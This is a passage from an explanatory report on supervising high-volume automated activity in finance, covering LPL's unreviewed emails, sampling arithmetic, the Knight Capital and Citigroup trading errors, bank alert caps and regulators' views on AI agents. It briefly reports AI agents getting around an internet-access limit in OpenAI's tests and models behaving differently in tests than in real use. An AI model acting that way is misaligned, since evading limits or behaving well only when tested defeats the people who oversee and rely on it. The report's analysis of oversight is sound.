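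By this test, the engineer who can read the invoice agent's log because he maintains the server is probably not the agent's supervisor. He would be more likely to count as one if he regularly suspended agents that misbehaved and the managers relied on him to do so.

### LPL's 28 million unreviewed emails

In 2013 FINRA fined the brokerage LPL Financial $7.5 million. InvestmentNews' *LPL hit with largest Finra fine ever for e-mail case* (2013) reports that a FINRA spokeswoman called it the organisation's largest fine in an email case. Thousands of LPL's representatives were independent contractors who sent email under their own business names. FINRA's *LPL to Pay $9 Million for Systemic Email Failures* reports that LPL failed to supervise 28 million of these emails over four years.

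FINRA counted at least 35 failures in LPL's email systems between 2007 and 2013. Over seven years, the firm neither kept nor reviewed 3.5 million Bloomberg messages. While moving to a cheaper archive, it lost access to hundreds of millions of emails, 80 million of which became corrupted. Besides the fine, LPL had to set up a $1.5 million fund for customers who had brought claims against it and might not have received emails they were entitled to. It settled without admitting or denying the charges.

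In a January 2012 letter, LPL told FINRA that it had discovered the problem with the contractors' emails in June 2011 and that there had been no red flags. FINRA found that some staff had had information that would have uncovered the problem as early as 2008, and that many employees knew of red flags. It faulted LPL for the misstatement as well as for the failure to review.

The volume of email was a poor excuse for LPL, because the firm had the option of sampling. Reading all 28 million emails at 30 seconds each would have taken about 233,000 hours, or 29 full-time reviewers for four years. A 5% sample would have needed one or two reviewers over the same period. If a reviewer cost $60,000 a year, reading everything would have cost about $7 million, close to the fine, and the sample about $350,000. The comparison with the fine is rough, because the fine also covered LPL's other failures.

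FINRA's announcement does not identify any fraud or customer loss that a reviewer would have found in the 28 million emails. A customer suing for negligence would have had to prove that reading them would have prevented a loss. FINRA could penalise the missing review without proof of a loss, which gives firms a reason to read their records even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

LPL's case was unusual mainly in scale. Earlier in 2013, five brokerages owned by the Dutch group ING had settled a similar case over millions of emails for $1.2 million, according to InvestmentNews' *LPL's $7.5M e-mail fine just latest in Finra crackdown*. LPL was faulted for its supervision again in August 2024, when the SEC found that it had failed to reasonably supervise employees who aided breaches of record-keeping rules (FINRA, 2025).

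FINRA blamed LPL's failures on growing without spending enough on its systems. Its head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, advised other firms to "make sure your business does not outgrow your compliance systems". A brokerage that deploys AI agents could outgrow its reviewers in an afternoon, whereas one that hires contractors does so over several years.

### What a 5% sample can find

The calculation for the invoice company also applies to a securities firm that reviews a random 5% of its messages. If *n* of the firm's messages are bad, and reviewers recognise every bad message they read, they have a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of finding at least one.

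| Bad messages | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

If a broker sends customers a misleading sales pitch every working day, the sample will almost certainly include one within six months. It will probably miss a single message asking a customer to wire money to the broker's personal account, although that message may do more damage than all the sales pitches. This is a good reason for Rule 3110 to single out messages about customers' money and securities instead of relying on the sample to include them.

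A sample will also miss most bad messages. Of 100 bad messages, a 5% sample will on average include five and leave 95 unread. A reviewer who searches for messages similar to those five, rather than only correcting them, may find the rest. The value of a sample therefore depends heavily on what the firm does after finding a bad message.

Real reviewers do worse than these figures. If they recognise only half of the bad messages they read, the chance of catching a single one falls to 2.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 falls to 92%. How the firm draws its sample can matter even more. The formula applies when the firm picks messages one by one. If it instead picks 5% of its agents' runs and reads those in full, the reviewer has only a 5% chance of seeing any of 100 bad messages from a single run, because the reviewer will see all of them or none. If the 100 messages come from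 100 different runs, the chance of seeing at least one is 99.4% again.

The number of messages a firm must sample to estimate how often they are faulty depends little on how many it sends. If 300 randomly chosen messages contain no fault, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its messages are faulty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. This holds whether it sent 10,000 messages or 10 million. But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 messages, and the firm can learn almost nothing from the sample about whether one of them caused serious harm.

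Speed is a bigger difficulty. On average, the first bad message that a 5% sample selects is the 20th. A broker who makes one mistake a week will take about five months to make that many, while an agent that makes one a second will take 20 seconds. If the reviewer reads the sample the next morning, the agent may have made tens of thousands more mistakes overnight. A sample is very likely to reveal a fault that an agent keeps repeating, but this does little for the firm unless someone reads the sample quickly and can stop the agent.

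### What FINRA has told firms about AI agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a client note by the law firm Debevoise. The FINRA report's chapter *GenAI* warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user intended, and reason in so many steps that people have trouble tracing what happened. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human checkpoint, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use, and having people regularly check the outputs for errors.

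Firms "may wish to consider" these suggestions, so a firm does not break a rule merely by keeping no prompt log. But Rule 3110 is binding and, according to the same chapter, applies whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA could therefore argue that a firm's system was not reasonably designed if its agents left no usable record.

In January 2026 Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, published observations from conversations with firms in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. He described agents that talk to customers, write software, look for fraud, monitor trading and execute trades. He wrote that they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. The post carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* nevertheless described strong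 logging and audit capabilities as emerging "baseline expectations". That goes further than Ruppert did, though it may be a good guess about what examiners will ask for.

The most concrete change so far is a proposal about marketing. A principal must now approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. Retail communications are written materials that go to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published in July, would let firms decide, based on risk, which communications need advance approval. One of FINRA's reasons is "the potential speed and volume of AI-generated communications". Firms that stopped approving everything would have to train their staff and check afterwards that staff were following the procedures. They would remain responsible for every communication, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

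So when there is too much material for people to approve, FINRA's response is to require less approval and rely more on later review. FINRA acknowledges that some communications may get less oversight, but expects no material loss of protection for investors. Its figures offer evidence both for and against this approach. Between 2023 and 2025, firms filed 172,898 retail communications with FINRA after first using them, and 10% did not fully comply with the rules, though some of the faults were technical. Since a principal should normally have approved this material already, approval seems unreliable, and requiring less of it may do little harm. However, FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review such filings in 2025, and an agent can send many misleading messages in that time.

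The proposal is not in force. In its October 2026 policy agenda, FINRA planned to file it with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. The agenda also listed guidance on AI tools, which FINRA was still preparing after a September roundtable, but no filing for a rule specifically about AI. Neither the oversight report's AI chapter nor Ruppert's post cites an enforcement case over an agent, so firms must infer from cases like LPL's how FINRA would treat an agent log that nobody had read.

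### Supervised like an employee or controlled like software

Suppose a brokerage has an agent that answers customers' emails and can move cash out of their accounts. The firm could treat it as a new employee, with a named supervisor who reads a sample of its messages and follows up on red flags. Much of FINRA's Rule 3110 already fits this approach, because it requires the firm to supervise its whole securities business and review the correspondence and transactions in it. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* takes this view and argues that a firm's obligations "shift materially" once an AI system can take action. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. The two positions are close. The duty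 to have a reasonable system stays the same, but a system that was reasonable for 50 brokers may be inadequate for an agent that does the work of thousands.

The comparison with an employee works less well under the Exchange Act. Section 15(b)(4)(E) applies to failure to supervise "another person who commits such a violation", and an AI agent is not a legal person. If the agent misleads a customer and no employee has broken the law, it is hard to see whose violation the supervisor failed to prevent. The SEC could try to charge the firm itself with the violation, and FINRA could rely on Rule 3110, but it would be difficult for the SEC to penalize a supervisor personally, as it did Gutfreund. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for AI for much the same reason.

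The problem does not arise if an employee has misused the agent. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* advises firms to investigate such misuse as they would other misconduct, including its cause, its extent and any harm to customers. This advice is sensible when a broker has told an agent to write to customers without approval, but less useful when everyone gave the agent proper instructions and it still did something wrong.

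Some of the tools for managing employees also make little sense for agents. Rule 3110 requires registered staff to attend an annual compliance meeting where they can ask questions. A broker will usually remember a stern warning and worry about being fired, but an agent may start its next run with no record of the correction unless someone has changed its instructions.

*Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* argues for treating agents as software. Gupta, who works on financial models and wrote to FINRA in a personal capacity, thinks it is wrong to frame the debate as a choice between advance approval and risk-based supervision, and that firms should have to demonstrate control over the system that produces the output. For the brokerage's agent, this could mean testing each new version before customers use it, capping the size of transfers and blocking payments to unfamiliar accounts.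 The argument is strongest for rare, irreversible actions, because a 5% sample would miss a single bad transfer 95% of the time, while a cap applies to every transfer. Market-access rules already require automatic limits on the orders that brokers send to exchanges.

But these controls catch only the problems their designer anticipated. The invoice agent's limit of £10,000 per payment did not stop a forged invoice for £8,200. The brokerage also cannot hold software to account for ignoring a warning. It therefore needs both the controls and a named employee who answers for them and has the time to read the alerts and the authority to switch the agent off. Randich similarly said that FINRA wanted accountable people looking at the results, and that this would matter more as firms adopted agents.

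That employee would have to respond to a bad message differently from a supervisor of human brokers. A misleading email from one broker is weak evidence about another, but if the firm runs 500 copies of an agent on the same model with the same instructions, a misleading email from one copy is a reason to suspect all of them. The SEC expected Salomon's executives to find out whether Mozer had done the same thing before. A supervisor of agents would have to check the agent's history in the same way and also search the logs of the other 499 copies, and would be wise to pause them first.

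## Trading algorithms: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Pausing a faulty system does little good if most of the damage happens in the first few minutes. On 1 August 2012 the American broker-dealer Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Ten years later a trader at Citigroup in London typed a number into the wrong box, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in 14 minutes. In both cases ordinary software, not an AI agent, carried out a mistake faster than people could work out what was happening, and produced warnings that nobody acted on. The regulators who fined the two firms were more concerned about missing automatic limits than about unread warnings.

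### Knight's eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an old function in SMARS called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a running count of shares to stop trading once a parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code elsewhere in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg.

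In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When orders arrived on 1 August with the flag set, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its count of executed shares no longer worked.

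SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each trade would need more than 16 years of full-time work to read the record.

Knight did have a much shorter record that could have revealed the fault in time. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Any one of them might have led someone to the missing code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. The wording was also unhelpful, because anyone who remembered that Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier might have taken "disabled" as good news.

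As the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit that nothing enforced. The firm's monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions but not their limits, raised no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

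### Why the SEC faulted the controls

The SEC charged Knight under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced the settlement as its first enforcement action under the rule.

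The SEC's order discusses the unread emails only briefly. It says Knight could have prevented the events of that day with either a procedure for including the emails in its monitoring or one requiring a second technician to check the servers. The SEC faulted the firm for having neither, and brought no case against the people who received the emails or anyone else at the firm.

Reading the emails would not have made Knight comply with the rule. The SEC dated the violation from 14 July 2011, when firms first had to comply, more than a year before the first email. Even someone who watched PMON constantly would only have seen trades that SMARS had already made, but the rule requires controls that stop bad orders from going out. The next software fault might also have produced no emails.

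Knight lacked a simple control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it and halted the program when they stopped matching. This could have caught the fault even if nobody at the firm remembered that Power Peg existed. A firm-wide capital limit that automatically blocked further orders would also have reduced the loss. The SEC added that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight's technicians had no such guidance and tried to repair the program while it was still trading.

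### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup, a person approved the mistake twice. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. A data feed had also failed, and the software substituted a price of −1, so the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

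At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most concerned soft blocks, which a trader can override. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list and showed no figure because of the missing data, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. Reading the whole list at five seconds a line would have taken about an hour. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". A final confirmation then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked OK.

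| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stop some orders | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejects others because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspends others after they start to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Remaining orders continue without suspension | 42 | $24.6bn |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the staff assigned to monitor the trades stopped none of it. Within six seconds the trading system had produced 284 alerts, one for each large order. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it, which usually served outside clients, did not escalate them. As share prices fell, the covering staff phoned around the firm and checked the news to find out why. At 09:07 the trader noticed a wrong figure in another system, and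 at 09:10:30, after several attempts, managed to cancel the order.

A second monitoring team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, after 30% settlement discounts. Both regulators criticised the monitoring but treated the lack of a hard block on the basket's total value as the main failure. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and the FCA found that it would have prevented the incident. London added a $4 billion limit 11 days later. That limit is still loose for a $58 million sale, because an extra zero would only raise the order to $580 million.

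Traders had probably stopped heeding the pop-up long before the 2022 error. After a small trading error in November 2020, a trader explained that traders saw it frequently, and internal reviews that year found that managers did not monitor how traders used overrides. An ordinary after-the-fact review of a month's overrides would not have required speed, and it might have shown that traders were dismissing warnings by habit.

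### The five-second alert and the stop control

Between these two failures, the EU adopted detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires live monitoring by the trader in charge of an algorithm and by risk staff who do not report to that trader. Alerts must come within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must have a process for acting on them as soon as possible. The firm must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours. OpenAI could have benefited from such a test before the summer of 2026, when its alerts came at weekends.

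Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds. At that rate, it would have lost another $100 million if someone had taken ten minutes to read an alert, call a colleague and agree to disconnect. Citigroup's alerts appeared almost as soon as its orders reached the trading system, but they made no difference because the people who received them did not pass them on.

Much of the regulation's protection therefore applies before an order reaches the market. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of their orders, the number of messages they send, and the number of times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When an algorithm reaches the repeat limit, the system shuts off until a designated person turns it back on, a control close to the one Knight needed. Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must be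 able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, covers pop-ups like Citigroup's. A block that the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader take an active step, such as re-entering the order. Re-entry might have exposed the Citigroup error, although the trader could have typed 58 million into the wrong box again. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to catch loops like Power Peg's.

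The regulation still expects firms to examine their records afterwards, but on a slower schedule. Their software for detecting market manipulation must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of it if part of the process is manual. Manipulation may only become apparent across many orders, whereas a $444 billion order is recognizable as a mistake from its size alone. For sudden errors of that kind, the duty to supervise falls mainly on the people who choose the limits, decide who sees the alerts and test the stop control, because someone who only has access to the log can do very little in time.

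### Limits for an AI agent

How well this approach works for AI agents depends on how many ways an agent can do harm. A trading algorithm affects the market through its orders, so a firm can put a limit at the last point before the exchange. In its advice on AI, ESMA notes that some firms use AI to generate trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders. It tells these firms to consider the risks of those signals when they design limits on the orders. The limits apply even if no one can follow the AI's reasoning.

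Similar limits could apply to an agent that can only pay bills. Besides its limit on each payment, the invoice company could cap the daily total and the number of payments an hour. It would also have to cap the total for each supplier, because an agent with a £10,000 limit might pay a £30,000 invoice in three parts. ESMA warns that human traders may split up blocked orders to get around limits in the same way.

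An agent with an email account, a web browser and the ability to run code has no single exit where a company can put such a limit. Software can check with arithmetic whether an order is too large or too far from the market price, but an email to a customer can pass similar checks on its length and address and still be false. Ruppert writes that agents can plan and act without predefined rules, which makes it hard to list in advance everything they must not do. A ban on scanning networks would have spoiled OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI did set a firm limit on internet access, but its agents got around it, whereas Knight's faulty router did not try to bypass its controls.

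A company could adapt the comparison that was missing at Knight and check whether an agent's actions match its task, rather than try to list every forbidden action. Paying three invoices should produce three payments and no changes to the supplier register. A rule that paused the agent before any unexpected change would have caught the Harlow payment, even if nobody had thought of forged invoices. But the rule would also pause the agent when a supplier had really changed banks, and a vague task such as "sort out the late deliveries" gives the software little to compare the actions with. If the rule pauses half of all runs, staff will soon click through it as Citigroup's traders did.

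Stopping an agent also has limits. A trading kill switch cancels orders that have not yet gone through, and cancelling Citigroup's order did not undo the $1.4 billion of sales. A company that stops an agent cannot recall the emails it has sent and may not recover the payments it has made. The company must know which agent to stop, and OpenAI did not know this during the Hugging Face intrusion. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause new problems, such as when it has changed an account number in one system but not in another. The EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down a trading algorithm without disrupting the market, and a company would need a similar plan for its agents.

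Many companies can slow their agents down, unlike most trading firms. A trading algorithm that waited an hour to react to a price would be useless, but an invoice due on Friday does not need to be paid within seconds on Monday morning. If the invoice company held every payment until four o'clock, the finance manager would have most of the day to check a short list, and nobody would need a five-second alert. Relying on limits instead of reading the logs is reasonable when the work has to be fast. A company that lets an agent act instantly for no particular reason has a much weaker excuse for not having had time to read them.

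People also need to read old records to find out whether the limits work. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk mistakenly traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system without considering broadly whether others could send mistaken orders, and the SEC criticised it for this. In May 2021 a software bug at Citigroup disabled a check for duplicate orders, and one system generated more than a million orders in a single share. Citigroup's risk staff got no alert because the check was disabled, and the exchange discovered the problem. A lack of alerts can mean that nothing is wrong or that the alerts are broken, so someone has to test the alerts or look at the underlying activity.

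### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

FINRA's December 2025 suggestions about agents were optional. The Bank of England went further in June 2026, after years of saying that existing rules could deal with AI. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank's deputy governor, discussed how agents affect markets and payments. Breeden told central bankers that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that requiring a person to be involved in every agent action was unlikely to be realistic, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had called for tighter safeguards on agents earlier that month.

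Breeden said the Bank was considering kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported a similar call in September from the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey. A market-wide switch is meant for a problem that may not be visible in any one firm's log. If agents at 100 firms each sell $10 million of shares in response to the same news, every firm may be within its limits, but the market has to absorb $1 billion of sales. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined this kind of interaction in November. That month, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that legitimate agents acting very quickly for bank customers could accelerate a bank run, according to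 CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

These are mostly warnings about what agents might do later. Breeden said that trading firms mainly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that gave full answers to an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

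Testing agents before deployment may also reveal less than testing conventional trading software. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, Breeden pointed to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests and in real use. Better testing could have exposed Power Peg's fault, because the function would have failed to count shares in a test just as it did in the market. If an agent behaves well only in tests, a company that bases the agent's limits on those tests may set them too loosely. It would then have to rely more on records of the agent's actions in real use.

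The FCA is not yet seeking new powers over AI. It has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. This could give firms a new reason to read the logs of runs that ended without harm, since they cannot report a near miss they haven't noticed. The change could also discourage firms from reading those logs, unless the FCA is prepared to penalise them for failing to do so.

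## Bank transaction alerts: when there are more alerts than reviewers

American authorities have already penalised banks for setting up their monitoring to give staff less to review. Banks must look for signs of money laundering among far more transactions than people could examine, so software selects the ones analysts see. Each bank configures this software itself, and U.S. Bank and TD Bank configured theirs to suit their budgets. U.S. Bank and its parent company agreed to pay $613 million in 2018, and TD Bank $3.1 billion in 2024.

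### From a transaction to a report

The main US law on the subject, the Bank Secrecy Act, requires every bank to have internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a named officer in charge of compliance. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, enforces the Act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks.

The software compares transactions with a set of rules, which banks call scenarios. One of TD Bank's scenarios covered personal accounts with at least two cash deposits totalling $9,000 or more over five business days. When an account matches a scenario, the software produces an alert. An analyst reviews the customer's history and either clears the alert or passes it on for investigation. If the investigator finds no reasonable explanation, the bank sends FinCEN a suspicious activity report, which the police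 and prosecutors can use.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), its settlement with TD Bank, describes a bank's duty to report transactions of at least $5,000 that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious. The bank generally has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file the report. "Reason to suspect" works much like constructive knowledge, because a bank cannot escape the duty by failing to draw an obvious conclusion.

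The threshold determines how many alerts analysts must review. If TD Bank had lowered its $9,000 figure to $5,000, the software would have flagged more launderers and more people who had just sold a car for cash. Every alert takes an analyst's time, while a missed launderer usually has no consequences for the bank until a regulator finds out. A bank therefore has a reason to set the threshold according to how many analysts it has.

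### A backlog of 5,200 alerts a month

Suppose a bank's software produces 10,000 alerts a month and each takes 20 minutes to review. The bank has ten analysts, who can each spend 160 hours a month on alerts.

Time needed: 10,000 × 20 minutes = 3,333 hours

Time available: 10 × 160 hours = 1,600 hours, enough for 4,800 alerts

The backlog grows by 5,200 alerts a month and reaches 62,400 after a year. An alert that joins the queue then will wait 13 months for an analyst. The bank might argue that the 30-day period does not start until an analyst reads the alert, but the customer can keep moving money while the alert waits. TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018, so a backlog of this size is plausible.

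The bank could hire 11 more analysts, which would cost about $880,000 a year if each cost $80,000. It could improve the filtering so that the software stopped flagging harmless patterns, such as a restaurant depositing similar takings every Monday. Or it could raise the threshold until the software produced only 4,800 alerts. Raising the threshold costs almost nothing, takes effect at once and makes the backlog figures look as good as hiring would.

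### U.S. Bank set its alerts by headcount

U.S. Bank ran 22 alert scenarios and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). An employee noted that the number of alerts the team worked was increasingly based "solely on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. Another setting blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. A June 2013 review of wire transfers also found that the software had flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100.

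The bank knew from its own tests that the caps were excluding suspicious activity. From 2007, investigators examined samples of activity that fell just below the cut-off. In November 2011, staff found that an average of 50% of the activity sampled over the past year had led to a report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives a range of 25% to 80%. Some employees wanted lower thresholds so that they could review more alerts. The bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012, and FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests showed an ongoing problem.

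The OCC had also recommended an independent review of the software. The employee who managed the software wrote the review himself and had a colleague sign it, assuring the colleague that by signing he was "not making any representation" that he had validated anything. The manager objected to outside auditors because they would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Officials hid the caps from the OCC, and in 2013 the chief compliance officer deleted references to them from a presentation for the chief executive.

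When the bank later re-examined its transactions, mostly over six-month periods, the software produced another 24,179 alerts. The bank filed 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of suspicious activity, or about one report for every 11 alerts. This rate was much lower than in the tests, but the tests had sampled only the activity closest to the cut-off.

Based on these figures, if each alert took 20 minutes and each report another day, the extra work would have occupied about 26 people for six months, almost doubling the team. At $80,000 a year each, they would have cost about $2 million a year, which suggests the caps saved roughly $10 million over the five years from 2009 to 2014. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) puts the combined penalties at $613 million. The largest part was $528 million under an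 agreement in which the parent company admitted its conduct and prosecutors deferred two criminal charges for two years. FinCEN assessed $185 million but collected $70 million after crediting payments to other authorities.

Reviewing more alerts would not have solved every problem. In 2011 an investigator at the bank examined the accounts of Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a jury later convicted, and told supervisors that he hid "behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed some of the accounts but filed no report until prosecutors subpoenaed it in November 2013. Meanwhile it accepted another $176 million from Tucker's business.

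### TD Bank left most of its transactions unscreened

While U.S. Bank suppressed alerts, TD Bank did not run most of its transactions through the monitoring software. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* reports that the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The unmonitored transactions included most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to 2022. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one of them with help from five employees.

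Transactions that the software never screens produce no alerts, so a backlog report could not have revealed this gap. In 2020, after the bank hired staff and paid for overtime, its main alert queue returned to "green" on internal reports, even though the software was still not screening most of the bank's transactions.

FinCEN attributed the failures largely to limits on spending. Executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", and the officer responsible for Bank Secrecy Act compliance listed working within it as an accomplishment in annual self-assessments. When a senior executive raised concerns about the backlogs in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering made several proposals, including looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

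The number of alerts also affected what the software looked for. At one meeting on high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not add false alarms, so staff could remove countries from the list but not add any. The bank monitored Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, with a scenario designed for wire transfers. The scenario raised an alert only if at least $10,000 arrived within five business days. Zelle limited transfers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender could reach the threshold only by sending the full 30-day limit within those five days.

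Some records did reach someone who could have acted. In 2020 a regular report on TD Bank's largest cash customers included a supposed clothing company that handled $8 million to $20 million in cash a quarter, even during part of the pandemic. An analyst highlighted the company, but the compliance officer's only comment was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly. Prosecutors later charged Da Ying Sze, who was associated with the company and whose network moved more than $400 million through the bank. Branch staff had also reported members of the network, but a manager told them they didn't need to report the same people's unusual activity for the next six months because an investigation was already open.

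TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to related charges, and agreed to pay $1.8 billion to the Justice Department. FinCEN imposed a further $1.3 billion penalty. ABA Banking Journal (2024) puts total penalties across all agencies at $3.1 billion. FinCEN also found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions. The bank admitted the facts in its guilty pleas, but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

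### Which responses regulators accept

The three responses to the backlog in the worked example compare as follows.

| Response | Alerts produced a month | Effect | Regulators' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 11 analysts | 10,000 | Analysts read every new alert | They accept it, and both banks eventually added staff |
| Filter out harmless patterns | 4,800 | 5,200 alerts disappear, mostly false alarms if the filter works | They accept it if the bank tests for missed suspicious activity |
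| Raise the threshold to suit ten analysts | 4,800 | 5,200 alerts disappear, and nobody knows what was in them | They reject it, and FinCEN calls caps based on staffing "reckless" |

The analysts' workload is the same whether better filtering or a higher threshold reduced the number of alerts. If the 5,200 discarded alerts resembled those that U.S. Bank later re-examined, about 450 of them would have led to a report each month. The bank could check this by reviewing a few hundred of the discarded alerts, using the same sampling arithmetic as a securities firm.

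Regulators do not object to every increase in a threshold. Prosecutors faulted U.S. Bank for basing its alerts on staffing instead of risk. A bank that raised a threshold because tests had found almost nothing suspicious below it would be in a much stronger position. FinCEN criticised TD Bank for adjusting its scenarios mainly to reduce false alarms, when it should also have checked for suspicious activity the scenarios missed.

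A bank can also stop offering a service it cannot monitor. For five years, U.S. Bank let non-customers send money through its branches, although its software did not screen those transfers. It ended the practice in July 2014. Ending a service loses revenue, but it reduces the monitoring work without hiding any transactions.

FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), proposed in April 2026, would give banks more freedom to decide where to direct their attention and have them concentrate on higher-risk customers. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. Regulators would generally act against a bank with a properly designed programme only for a "significant or systemic failure" in running it, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN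 Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. Effective use of AI would count in a bank's favour.

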